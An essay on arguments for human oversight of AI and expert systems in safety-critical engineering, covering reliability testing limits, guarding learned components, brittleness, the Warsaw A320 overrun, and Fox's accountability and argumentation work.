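Suppose a program fails randomly at a constant average rate of r failures an hour. Its probability of running for t hours without failing is exp(−rt). If engineers run it for t hours and see no failure, they can say with a confidence of 1 − exp(−rt) that the true rate is below r, because a program with a rate of r or more would have failed by then with at least that probability. For 99 per cent confidence, rt must reach 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. To claim less than one failure per billion hours, engineers would therefore need 4.6 billion hours of running without failure, or about 525,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, the test would take 525 years.

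A protection system rarely has to act, so engineers measure its reliability per demand instead of per hour. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a study group for Britain's nuclear safety advisory committee, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) calculated that claiming fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. The times in the last column are based on the Sizewell B computer, for which each test took about five minutes.

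| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tests needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 demands | 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 demands | 4.6 million | 44 years |

The study group thought that a failure rate of one in 10,000 was about the lowest that testing could demonstrate, at considerable expense. Even that assumes a simulator that produces each type of emergency as often as it occurs in reality, and a tester who judges every result correctly.

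Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with what the engineer believed beforehand. For an engineer who starts out knowing nothing, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 faultless hours, it has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a 1 per cent chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. An even chance of a billion more faultless hours requires a billion hours of testing. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but an engineer who wants an even chance of a million faultless hours after testing for only a thousand must start out more or less believing that the program will achieve it.

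Such a belief is hard to justify. A company's record with earlier products gives only limited support, because even if its method has met the target ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of only 11/12 that the method will meet it again. Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either, because the common faults turn up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures that the program had achieved by then. After 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

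The same calculations apply to any complex program, not only to AI, and such programs were already controlling aircraft. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the A320, which it had certified. The committee that wrote the certification guidance set no numerical limit on software errors because it had found no method of estimating them that it could trust. It asked for good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes later guidance that, for the same reason, leaves out methods for predicting reliability.

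Flight software has done well on these terms. The 1998 study group noted that some of it had run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing, but that regulators do not have this knowledge when they must decide whether to let a new system fly. That is fair, but a regulator who accepts conventional software on the basis of good practice cannot consistently reject an expert system merely because nobody has tested it for half a million years. The rejection is justified only if the expert system is worse in some other way, which steps 3 and 4 are meant to identify.

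### Programs without a specification

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, which no test can do. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that people and proof-checking programs make mistakes, and that a proof is about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that the set of such problems was "now empty". Later work has made that assessment partly out of date. In 2009, an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification.

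Most expert systems had no specification against which the program could be proved correct. Rushby pointed out that this also undermines testing, since a tester who does not know the right answer cannot count failures. A wrong diagnosis may look reasonable until a pathologist does an autopsy or a mechanic strips down the engine. He found no systematic failure data for any AI software, so nobody could tell whether the usual reliability models would apply to it. He also quoted two specialists, Green and Keyes, who said that customers did not demand verification because nobody knew how to do it, and that nobody learned how because no customer demanded it.

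One approach was to have human experts judge a program's answers. In a trial of the medical program Mycin, the evaluators mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and asked a panel of experts to assess them without knowing who or what had produced each one. The panel approved 65 per cent of Mycin's recommendations and no more than 62.5 per cent of any person's. This is good evidence that Mycin's advice was as good as the people's. But an engineer could not use the trial to show fewer than one failure in 1,000, because the experts rejected about a third of the program's answers and there was no agreed standard for telling a failure from a difference of opinion.

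Rushby still saw a use for proof, and he used a toy expert system that packs groceries to show how one could prove a limit on how badly a program performs. A bag counts as full when it holds six large items, twelve medium ones or twenty-four small ones, and it may break if it carries 30 pounds. Large items weigh at most 4 pounds, and medium and small items at most 2. With six products on sale and up to 100 items in an order, a tester would have to try about 8 × 10⁷⁷ orders. A proof instead checks the rules one by one. The rule for large items can load a bag with at most 24 pounds (6 × 4), as can the rule for medium items (12 × 2). The rule for small items is unsafe because it allows twenty-four in a bag, and fifteen can weigh 30 pounds.

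Step 3 is therefore too sweeping. Rushby had no definition of a well-packed bag, but he could prove that certain rules would never break one. The method works less well for classification. There is no independent definition of a hostile aircraft, although one can require the program to treat an aircraft as hostile if its fire-control radar has locked on.

The problem with this solution is that it leaves the expert system only the part that nobody can specify. If engineers can state the limit for a reactor exactly, for example that injection must start whenever the coolant falls below a certain level, they can build that rule into a simple relay and no longer have to trust the expert system with it. Rushby came close to this point when he concluded that the software with the strictest requirements should show the least "AI-like" behaviour. For critical uses, he recommended abandoning rule-based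 systems whose rules had no causal model of the plant or the patient behind them.

### Systems that change after the test

The 1998 study group warned that even a small change to a program can ruin it. Engineers once made a change to the software in American telephone switches that they thought too small to test, and it brought down the long-distance network of the eastern seaboard for several hours. The group wrote that in many cases the only safe course is to treat a changed program as a new one and evaluate it again.

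This is a serious problem for a system that learns in service. Each time a self-tuning controller recalculates its gains, it becomes in effect a different controller. Engineers might test it on 4,600 demands without a failure, but they would have to restart the count after the next adjustment. The study group also concluded that the reliability of systems that learn must be assumed to change as they evolve, and that past good behaviour does not guarantee good behaviour in future.

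But step 4 does not apply to every neural network. A developer can train a network, fix its weights and then install it, after which it changes no more than any other program. If the network diagnoses faults, the developer can also test it on simulated ones. Rushby suggested this method for rule-based programs that diagnose electrical circuits. The tester puts a fault into a mathematical model of the circuit, gives the resulting symptoms to the program and checks whether it names the right fault. The model supplies the correct answers, so a computer can run thousands of tests. If the target is one failure in 1,000 demands and the model is realistic, the argument gives no reason in principle why a fixed network could not pass.

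In practice, networks of the time seldom got everything right. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997) explained in *Combining diverse neural nets* that many different functions can fit the same training examples, and the one a network learns may differ from the correct one elsewhere. Networks also cope better with inputs that lie between their training examples than with inputs outside that range, and the conditions in a serious accident may well be outside it. Sharkey and Sharkey proposed training several networks that make different mistakes, an idea borrowed from software engineering, where several teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a majority vote.

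How much majority voting helps depends on whether the networks fail on the same inputs. If three networks each give a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, the majority is wrong in only about 3 cases in 10,000. If all the errors instead fall among the hardest tenth of the inputs, where each network is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each network's overall error rate is still 1 per cent, but the majority is wrong in about 28 cases in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini reported that in experiments with conventional programs, voting had improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

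Sharkey and Sharkey graded sets of networks by how their errors overlap. At the best level, no two networks fail on the same input. At the next, some networks fail on the same input, but the majority is always right. Below that, the majority is sometimes wrong, but at least one network always has the correct answer. At the lowest level, some inputs make every network fail. Their laboratory applied the approach to a diesel engine. In work with simulated data, three networks voting together diagnosed every test case correctly.

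These grades, like the perfect score, hold only for a particular test set. By the earlier arithmetic, a perfect score on 1,000 representative cases would support a claim, with 99 per cent confidence, of fewer than about one error in 220. That might well be enough for an engine monitor that alerts a mechanic when an inspection is needed, but it would fall short of the Sizewell B target by a factor of nearly five.

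### The verdicts of 1998

Bev Littlewood chaired the nuclear study group, whose members included Lisanne Bainbridge, the critic of supervisory control, and the software specialists Robin Bloomfield and Brian Randell. The group also presented evidence in favor of computers. It reported that the computers in Canada's CANDU reactors had run for 288 computer-years by 1991 and that all their failures had been safe, whereas about a quarter of the failures in the conventional parts of the same system had been potentially dangerous.

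The group was much more cautious about expert systems and neural networks. It did not consider them dependable enough "at present" for the most safety-critical applications, and gave the problem of learning as one reason. In a separate passage, it did not recommend probabilistic rule-based systems or neural networks for systems of high integrity. It said they can behave unpredictably and make recommendations that nobody can readily validate, which makes them hard for users and maintainers to understand. The group cited no record of failures by such systems. Like the five-step argument, its case rested on how little anyone could show about them.

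The standard IEC 61508, which began to appear in the same year, took a similar position in a table that rates software design techniques at each safety integrity level. The table makes no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at level 1 and rates it "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4. Developers may still use a technique with that rating if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The entry covers only the use of AI to predict and correct faults in a running system, so it leaves open how to rate a neural network that controls a valve.

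The second edition, in 2010, kept the entry. It also shows that the testing problem had little to do with AI. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that this edition highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at level 4, although another part of the edition says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. A function in continuous use at level 4 must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence would take 460 million hours without a dangerous failure.

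### Why the argument does not favour people

The first four steps apply to people as well, so if they rule out a neural network, they also rule out a human operator. Step 5 is therefore not a reason to give a person the final decision. No airline can test a pilot for 4.6 billion hours, and nobody has a specification of a good reactor operator that would support a proof. People also change after the examination, as they learn, forget and get tired.

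Rushby noted that people "are permitted a degree of fallibility" that nobody accepts in a machine with a serious job. He thought that people bring other qualities to a problem, such as common sense and self-awareness. But he also reported research that casts doubt on expert judgement. In one experiment, experts predicting students' grades at the University of Oregon scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, while a formula that gave each piece of information equal weight scored 0.60. Such formulas do well only for certain kinds of judgement, which may not include diagnosing a reactor accident.

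Some engineers held that the operator should always have the final say in an emergency, and others that simple hard-wired equipment was best. The 1998 study group treated this as a design choice, which designers should make by comparing the strengths and weaknesses of people, computers and hardware, and then justify in the safety case. It suggested giving computers the tasks that are boring, repetitive, made up of many simple steps or too fast for a person, and leaving people to handle situations that nobody has anticipated, since nobody knows how to program for them.

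At Sizewell B, the automatic system has prime responsibility for the first 30 minutes after signs of a dangerous fault, and operators cannot override its actions to shut the reactor down. They may take only steps known to be harmless, such as switching in additional cooling. Giving a computer this authority was consistent with the industry's wariness of neural networks, because the program was fixed, its reliability target was modest and a hard-wired system backed it up. The argument from reliability favours the component whose reliability engineers can best demonstrate, which may well be a simple device such as a relay.

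There are two better reasons to prefer a person, though neither is decisive. A design fault is present in every copy of a program, so the same emergency can defeat all of them, while different operators will not all make the same mistake. There are also long records of how often pilots and operators fail, whereas there were almost none for expert systems. The study group added that taking a decision away from the operator gives more responsibility to the designers, so it does not remove human error. Designers can work without the pressure of an emergency, but they don't know exactly what it will be.

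Robertson suggested as a compromise that occasional inaccuracies may be acceptable in systems that support operators rather than replace them. Engineers would then have to show that the operator and program together are reliable, rather than the program alone. The compromise works only if the operator catches enough of the program's errors, which engineers would have to measure.

### Remove it, fence it or withdraw

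By 2000, customers were asking for AI in safety-critical products anyway. Ken Frith, a safety consultant, raised the problem that autumn on a University of York mailing list about safety-critical systems. He had usually advised clients against using AI for safety-critical functions, but they were becoming harder to persuade, and he feared that they would eventually use it against the safety community's advice. He asked how anyone could provide assurance for "something that has the ability to change itself". Littlewood, Nancy Leveson, Peter Ladkin and Martyn Thomas, all prominent in software safety, joined the discussion.

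Harper recorded the practical advice that came out of it. Engineers should first try to redesign the system without the AI. If the customer would not allow that, they should isolate the AI or put conventional interlocks around it, based on an ordinary hazard analysis. If no interlock could make it safe, they should withdraw from the project. Ladkin thought professional codes would protect engineers who withdrew, because he read the British Computer Society's code as requiring them to tell a customer when the state of the art cannot deliver what the contract demands. He wrote that if every safety analyst kept to such a code, the customer would have to "give up, or face jail".

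The engineers trusted equipment whose behaviour they could analyse, and they relied on it for safety. None of the three options put a person in charge of the AI.

Removing the AI may reduce performance less than customers expect. Rushby described a comparison of methods for forecasting the severity of hailstorms from radar images. Across 453 cases, an expert system scored 0.38 and a simple weighted sum of the same kind of information scored 0.36. The weighted sum could not explain its forecasts or recognise an exceptional case, but it was far cheaper to build and easy to analyse. Other tasks may have no simple substitute, and safety then depends entirely on the fence.

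Harper relayed the advice but did not share all the pessimism behind it. He thought mathematical proof had set a false standard for intelligent systems. A proof can show that a program matches its description, but whether the described behaviour will be safe in the real world is a scientific question, which engineers have to settle by trying to disprove their theory. He also observed that automatic flight systems already generated commands on their own, and asked what, if nobody could certify such systems, that implied about the ones already in service.

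### The fence since 2000

Later research has concentrated on the second option. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe a neural network that may keep learning while it helps to control a jet engine. Engineers analyse the hazards beforehand and set limits that the network's output cannot cross. Step 4 is then much weaker, because the safety claim is about the limits, which stay the same however the network changes.

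Fixed limits can be wrong, though. In normal operation, the controllers keep the engine's compressors 6.6 per cent away from surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine. A pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs maximum thrust, and would accept a margin of 1 per cent and much hotter turbine blades to get it. Kurd and colleagues also found it impractical to work out such limits for controllers with many inputs. They proposed letting the system revise its own limits in flight as the risks change. That would make the system more useful in an emergency, but someone would have to show that the revisions are safe.

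Standards bodies have begun to replace the single line in IEC 61508. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which gives guidance but imposes no requirements, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate set of methods is yet known for the third. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes a research agenda, a sign that the field does not yet have a settled method.

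Robin Bloomfield, from the 1998 study group, and John Rushby returned to the problem in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that engineers can rely on a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard it, some of them conventional and highly assured. They admit that this is difficult when the guard has to perceive the world. For example, a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles must first detect them, which usually requires machine learning too. For such cases they suggest using several different detectors and restricting each to a narrow set of conditions, so that the safety case does not depend entirely on any single learned component.

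## The argument that designers cannot foresee every situation

A program that follows its specification exactly can still meet a situation its designers did not plan for. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, made this their main reason for keeping capable operators in the control room. They worked at Risø, the Danish national laboratory, and had presented a first version of the paper in 1985. They argued that no designer can work out in advance the right response to every disturbance in the life of a plant. Automatic equipment carries out the responses its designers did work out, and in other situations it may do nothing useful or even do harm. A person can notice that a situation is new and improvise. Someone therefore has to be present to finish the designers' work, and they called the operator the designer's "representative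 on site".

This argument is about coverage, whereas the argument from reliability was about evidence. The three rules for coolant leaks contained no errors, but they did not cover a broken steam-generator tube. More testing would not expose such a gap if the people who chose the tests had the same accidents in mind as the people who wrote the rules. The two arguments also favour different remedies. Doubts about reliability are a reason to use simple devices that engineers can analyse, such as relays, but these devices cannot improvise when something happens that their designers did not foresee.

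### What operators add to a design

Rasmussen and Goodstein described a decision as a ladder. On the way up, the decision maker observes the plant, identifies its state, works out the consequences and ranks the goals. On the way down, they plan a response and carry it out. Experienced operators skip most of the rungs because they have learned which action fits a certain pattern of alarms. Knowledge engineers often collected these associations when they interviewed experts. An expert system could therefore contain the experts' shortcuts but lack the slower reasoning they use when no shortcut fits.

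Written procedures have the same weakness. Designers analyse a set of typical events, such as a large loss of coolant or a small break in a steam tube, and write instructions for each. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought it unreliable for operators to follow these as orders, because real events vary more than these categories. The equipment available during an event also depends on maintenance schedules and on mistakes in earlier repairs. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, some engineers proposed procedures that start from symptoms instead of named events. But designers still had to anticipate the symptoms, and Rasmussen and Goodstein expected "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events".

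To depart from a procedure or override an interlock safely, an operator has to know why the designers put it there. Manuals explain how a pump behaves, but seldom why it has a particular interlock. When operating companies asked their suppliers such questions, someone often had to search the minutes of old project meetings, because the person who knew the answer had moved to another job. Having people in the control room is therefore not enough. Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, had already called it "clearly inadequate" to automate the well-understood functions and leave people to cope with everything else. They wanted designers to give even unforeseen situations some structure. An operator who cannot name a fault can still establish how the plant has departed from its intended state.

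Computers can help people deal with unforeseen situations, which weakens the claim that only people can deal with them. Suppose the primary circuit is losing 20 kilograms of water a second and none of it is collecting in the containment building. A program that compares the two figures will show that water is escaping by another route, even if nobody wrote a rule about broken tubes. Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed that computers continually check the plant's mass and energy balances in this way and display the results without recommending an action. Automatic protection can also respond to problems whose causes nobody foresaw. For example, a device can shut the reactor down whenever the pressure passes a limit, whatever made the pressure rise.

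Rasmussen and Goodstein accepted automatic action where time was too short or the consequences too serious to leave the matter to people. They added that designers were rarely confident enough in such equipment to leave it unwatched. Operators usually had instructions to check that it worked and to step in if it did not, and safety assessors found it very hard to predict when operators would overrule it by mistake. The argument supports having operators who understand the design and can act on that understanding, but it does not by itself justify giving them the final say over every function.

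### Brittleness

Engineers call a program brittle if it works well in the situations its designers had in mind but fails abruptly outside them. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, traced brittleness to such programs' incomplete models of the world. Expert systems were especially prone to it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that programs of Mycin's kind concentrated on a single task and mostly used ready-made tactics instead of reasoning from first principles. Their knowledge bases often did not state the limits of their knowledge. Such a program cannot recognise a case that its knowledge does not cover. If it contains rules only about infections, it will look for an infection in a patient whose fever has some other cause.

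Harper recounts that early mobile robots could stack simple blocks in a room with plain walls. They planned their actions by logical inference from a model of their surroundings. When researchers took them outdoors and gave them everyday objects, the robots mostly stood still or blundered into things. Much of their earlier success had come from the room, which the researchers had unintentionally arranged to suit the program.

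In August 1992, twenty psychologists, computer scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction met in Vienna to discuss how knowledge-based systems could reduce experts' mistakes. One participant proposed that every expert system should contain a description of the limits of its knowledge, so that it could warn users who applied it out of context. This would have corrected the omission that Bobrow and colleagues described, but only for limits that somebody had thought to write down.

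Another participant, from Crete, described local doctors who recommended immediate surgery where the textbooks prescribed medication and return visits. The doctors knew that their patients came from remote villages and were unlikely to keep up the treatment. A program that followed the textbooks would have given these patients advice that was correct in theory but useless to them, because the textbooks did not account for their circumstances.

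Most participants were not interested in replacing people with software. They gave several reasons, including the cost of automation and the impossibility of guaranteeing error-free software, but only one concerned foresight: countless situations are too poorly structured to automate. Their agreement is also weak evidence for Rasmussen's argument because he was one of the organisers and the meeting was meant to find ways of helping experts. Many preferred to redesign equipment so that people made fewer errors, and most were interested in programs that would help people notice and recover from their errors.

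### When the person only serves the program

Designers usually dealt with brittleness by keeping a person "in the loop" to make the final decision. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, called this the typical "safety valve". Whether it works depends on what the person has been doing before the program fails. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described the usual arrangement, in which the program asks for data, the person supplies them, and the program produces an answer for the person to accept or reject. The person in effect served as an interface between the program and the world. Woods quoted an account of software for laying out integrated circuits that completed all but five wires of a layout. The engineer who had to connect them did not know why the program had put anything where it did, and had to think the problem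 through again from the beginning.

Roth, Bennett and Woods studied this arrangement experimentally in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (1987). Technicians used an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. Knee and Schryver report in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration* (1989) that the technicians and the program together performed worse when the technicians had a passive role, such as supplying information or following the program's directions. The program depended on them to cope with variations its designers had not anticipated, but the passive role generally prevented them from doing so.

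This is probably because a technician needs some idea of the fault to see that the program is pursuing the wrong one. Technicians form that idea by investigating, so those who only answer the program's questions may have none when it goes astray. Roth and colleagues found it ironic that designers often justify automation by citing the incompetence of the same people who will have to step in when the machine meets something outside its design. Their result supports the claim that people complete the design, but only if designers leave them enough of the work to follow what is happening.

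A program can also affect a person's judgement by giving its answer too early. Smith and colleagues tested versions of a flight-planning aid on 30 pilots, and *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. When the computer suggested a route early, it could change how people assessed the situation and compared the alternatives. People whose assessment has shifted towards the program's are less likely to notice what it has missed.

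Woods observed in 1985 that researchers knew very little about how well people can tell a program's good answers from its bad ones. He suggested measuring separately how well a person distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and how much evidence the person wants before rejecting an answer. An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose a program gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong because the cases fall outside its design. A good operator rejects 16 of the 20, but also rejects 49 of the 980 right answers, or 5 per cent. The operator must then answer those 65 cases without the program. The program alone would have made 20 errors, and 4 of them still get through, so the operator improves on it only by getting fewer than 16 of the 65 wrong. If the operator gets a third of them wrong, the combined result is worse than the program's alone. Demanding more evidence before rejecting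 an answer would reduce the needless rejections, but would also let more of the program's errors through.

### The overrun at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two people died. The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach faster, as their manual advised. They also banked slightly to allow for a crosswind, but by then the wind had shifted behind them. The aircraft touched down fast and well along the runway on its right main wheels, and the left wheels followed about nine seconds later.

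An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Opening the spoilers or reversers in flight could be disastrous, so the A320's designers had the computers check first that the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers would open only if there was weight on both main legs of the landing gear, and the spoilers only if there was that weight or the wheels were spinning fast. At Warsaw, the wings were still producing lift, the aircraft was leaning to one side, and the wheels were skidding on water, so the aircraft was on the runway for several seconds before it met either condition.

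Harper argued that the design had no flaw and that holding the brakes back was correct. If the brakes act on one side before the weight has settled evenly, the aircraft can veer off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as dangerous as running off the end. The crew might also take off again and make a second attempt at landing. Harper thought the main cause of the accident was that air traffic control had misinformed the pilots about the wind.

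The Polish investigators instead gave the cause as the crew's wrong decisions and actions after the warning of wind shear. They added that features of the aircraft's design had limited the use of its braking systems, and that the manual gave too little information about the longer landing distance. Harper's defence is reasonable for the wheel brakes but less convincing for the spoilers. The spoilers act on both wings and would have helped to put the missing weight on the wheels, but the logic kept them from deploying until the weight was there. Airbus later reduced the load that the logic required, which suggests that the original threshold could have been better.

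The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification did not suit the conditions. People are supposed to complete the design in such cases. The pilots knew that they were on the runway and using it up, which the software had failed to detect. But they could not act on this knowledge because they had no control that would open the spoilers or reversers before the software's criteria were met. A manual override would have helped them, but it would also have allowed another crew to open the spoilers in the air by mistake.

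The crew would have done better to abandon the approach, or perhaps to take off again soon after touching down, while enough runway remained. But to do either, they had to realise that the wind was now behind them and that their extra speed was lengthening the landing. Their prepared response to wind shear did not suit the conditions, much as the designers' braking logic did not. The Warsaw accident is strong evidence that designers cannot foresee everything, but much weaker evidence that people will notice when a situation is new.

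### Whether people cope better

Psychologists had studied human judgement for decades, but few knowledge engineers had read their research. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) introduced a review of this research by Lehner and Adelman, who warned against taking expert knowledge at face value. People estimate probabilities badly, and their preferences can be inconsistent. Even experts forget things and become overloaded. These problems are likely to be worse in an accident, when alarms are sounding and the operator has to judge which of several unfamiliar faults is most probable.

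Fox contrasted this with the work of James Shanteau, a psychologist who had argued in 1987 that researchers paid too much attention to incompetence. Shanteau had asked what makes good experts good, and found that they know which information is relevant, when to make an exception to a general rule, and which decisions to leave alone. They also adapt when conditions change and find new solutions.

These findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. Someone can be poor at estimating the probability of a pump failure and still see at once that a procedure does not fit the current situation. The argument for completing the design depends mainly on the abilities that Shanteau described. His list shows what good experts can do, but it does not show how often an ordinary operator will do it during an accident.

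Woods reported that operators tend to fix on their first assessment of a situation and stop considering alternatives too soon, which casts doubt on the premise that people notice when a case is new. This happened at Three Mile Island. The automatic system started emergency injection, but the operators cut it back because a gauge led them to believe that there was too much water in the system. Coolant was actually escaping through a valve that had stuck open. The automatic response was correct, although nobody had programmed the system to recognise that particular accident.

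Accident statistics do not settle the question. Knee and Schryver cite an estimate that human error played some part in 70 to 90 per cent of major accidents in aviation, power generation and the process industries. This estimate includes the times people failed but omits the times an operator corrected something the designers had missed, because those often leave no accident to investigate. But successful recoveries can mislead too. Knee and Schryver also cite the psychologist James Reason, who thought that serious incidents tend to be novel and that plants generally return to a safe state through a mixture of laborious effort and good luck.

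The comparison also depends on the person's condition and on the machine. Inagaki, who accepts the argument for completing the design, points out that people may lose their advantage when they are tired or short of time. Fox thought programs might acquire some of the experts' strengths. He wanted a decision program that could, without being told, recognise that a decision was needed, work out what kind it was, form the options and revise all of this as new information arrived. Its designers would still not have foreseen every situation, but they could no longer assume that it would fail abruptly in an unforeseen one. They would have to compare it with the people who were to supervise it.

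Even where people handle unforeseen situations better than machines do, there may be too few of them. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The company said that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed thousands of such junctions during the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm what to do, and these came in faster than the staff could answer them. Waymo's engineers had foreseen a dead traffic light and provided a person to help with it, but had not planned for so many cars needing help at once. A reactor has its own operators, whereas a remote team that serves a whole fleet can make up for gaps in the design only if unfamiliar situations arrive a few at a time.

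## The argument that someone must be able to answer for a decision

The arguments from reliability and foresight are about preventing harm. John Fox was also concerned with what happens after a patient is harmed, when somebody has to explain why. Fox had trained as a psychologist, ran a computing laboratory at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, and had founded *The Knowledge Engineering Review*. In a 1990 editorial in that journal, Fox described a growing fear that expert systems would cause catastrophic errors and, worse, catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish.

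Fox set two requirements. If a decision leads to an error, people must be able to find out the reasons for it. And a skilled supervisor should be able to overrule the program where it is "practical and appropriate". He did not lay out the argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. A program that advises on dangerous matters will sometimes be wrong, even when it works as intended.
2. Somebody owes an explanation to the people it harms, and has to stop the error from happening again.
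3. Nobody can explain the error, or have good grounds for stepping in beforehand, without knowing what the decision rested on.
4. The program must therefore be able to show what its decisions rest on.
5. Where a skilled person has the time to use this information, that person should be able to overrule the program.

Step 5 does not follow from the first four. A program could record its reasons in full and still act alone, so investigators could learn why it went wrong, but nobody could have stopped it. The missing premise is that whoever has to answer for a decision must have had the power to change it. Billings made this point in reply to the planners of automated air traffic control. Fox's qualification also allowed systems that no supervisor could overrule in time.

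### One prescription, item by item

Fox listed seven things that supervisors and auditors should be able to examine. Suppose that a cancer patient arrives at a hospital with a fever and a low white cell count, and a program recommends the antibiotic gentamicin. Two days earlier, another hospital had given the patient cisplatin, a cancer drug that, like gentamicin, can damage the kidneys.

| What the program must show | In this case | A mistake it could reveal |
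|---|---|---|
| Options | Gentamicin, an antibiotic that is easier on the kidneys, or waiting for laboratory results | Nobody has entered a newer drug |
| Data | Temperature, blood counts, kidney tests, allergies, recent treatment | The record omits the cisplatin |
| Assumptions | Last week's kidney tests still hold | The kidneys have since got worse |
| Conclusions | The patient probably has a bacterial infection | The fever is a reaction to a transfusion |
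| Goals | Cure the infection without delaying the next chemotherapy | The patient has decided to stop chemotherapy |
| Methods | Weigh arguments for and against, for want of reliable statistics | Good statistics now exist |
| Characteristics of the procedure | It applies to adults with healthy kidneys | The patient is a child |

A doctor who knows about the cisplatin can see that it is missing from the data and overrule the program. If nobody notices and the patient's kidneys fail, an investigator can see from the same display that the fault lay in the record, not the rules. Rewriting the rules would not fix this, because the two hospitals would still not be sharing their records. The display also affects who should answer for the harm, because a doctor who had the cisplatin letter on the desk is more responsible than one who had no means of knowing.

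### Arguments for and against

A program can show its reasons only if they are in a form that people can read. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (Fox and Krause, 2013), which dates from 1991, proposed a method called argumentation, in which the program builds arguments of the form (P, S, G). P is a proposition, such as "give gentamicin". S is a sign that indicates whether the argument confirms, supports, opposes or eliminates P. G is the grounds, meaning the facts used and the theory that connects them with P.

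The program then sorts the options by rule. An option is *conceivable* if no argument eliminates it. A conceivable option is *possible* if at least one argument supports it, and *confirmed* if at least one argument confirms it. A possible option is *plausible* if no argument opposes it. With a complete record, one argument supports gentamicin because the drug kills the likely bacteria, and another opposes it because of the cisplatin, so gentamicin is possible but not plausible. The gentler antibiotic is plausible because there is an argument for it and none against. If the patient were allergic to it, an argument would eliminate it, and it would no longer be conceivable.

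A doctor can follow this in a few seconds, but it is crude, because an argument about cost counts against an option as much as one about kidney failure. Fox and Krause accepted that the categories were coarse, but replied that where statistics are scarce, finer numerical distinctions give only "illusory precision".

Some evidence also suggested that readable reasoning need not be less accurate. In a 1980 study, Fox and two colleagues used the records of about 400 patients with one of five stomach or bowel conditions to compare a probability calculation with a set of plain if-then rules. Both were right in about 70 per cent of cases, and the rules needed only half as much information about symptoms. A later simulation by Chard found that a purely symbolic program differed from a probabilistic one only on diagnoses that at most 3 per cent of patients had. Chard saw no disadvantage as long as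 the symbolic program could be made to detect these rarer conditions. This requirement matters a great deal for safety, since a busy doctor is also likely to miss a rare disease.

### Safety rules inside the decision

In the early 1990s, Fox set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) to put these ideas into practice. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported a budget of £1.3 million over three years, with funding from a British government programme on safety-critical systems. The cancer researchers were to build a system for managing patients. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, planned one for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. The law firm Masons studied who should be sued if things went wrong.

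To deal with consequential safety, the danger that remains even when a knowledge base has no errors, Fox and colleagues wanted the program to apply explicit safety rules while it was making a decision. Hammond, Harris and colleagues (1994), in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, drew up such rules for cancer treatment. They started from the written protocols that govern clinical trials. A clinic may use as many as 40 of these, each 30 to 50 pages long. One of their general rules says not to take action A during action B if:

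- B is a necessary part of the treatment plan;
- B has an effect that could be hazardous;
- A makes that effect worse or more likely; and
- there is an alternative to A that does not.

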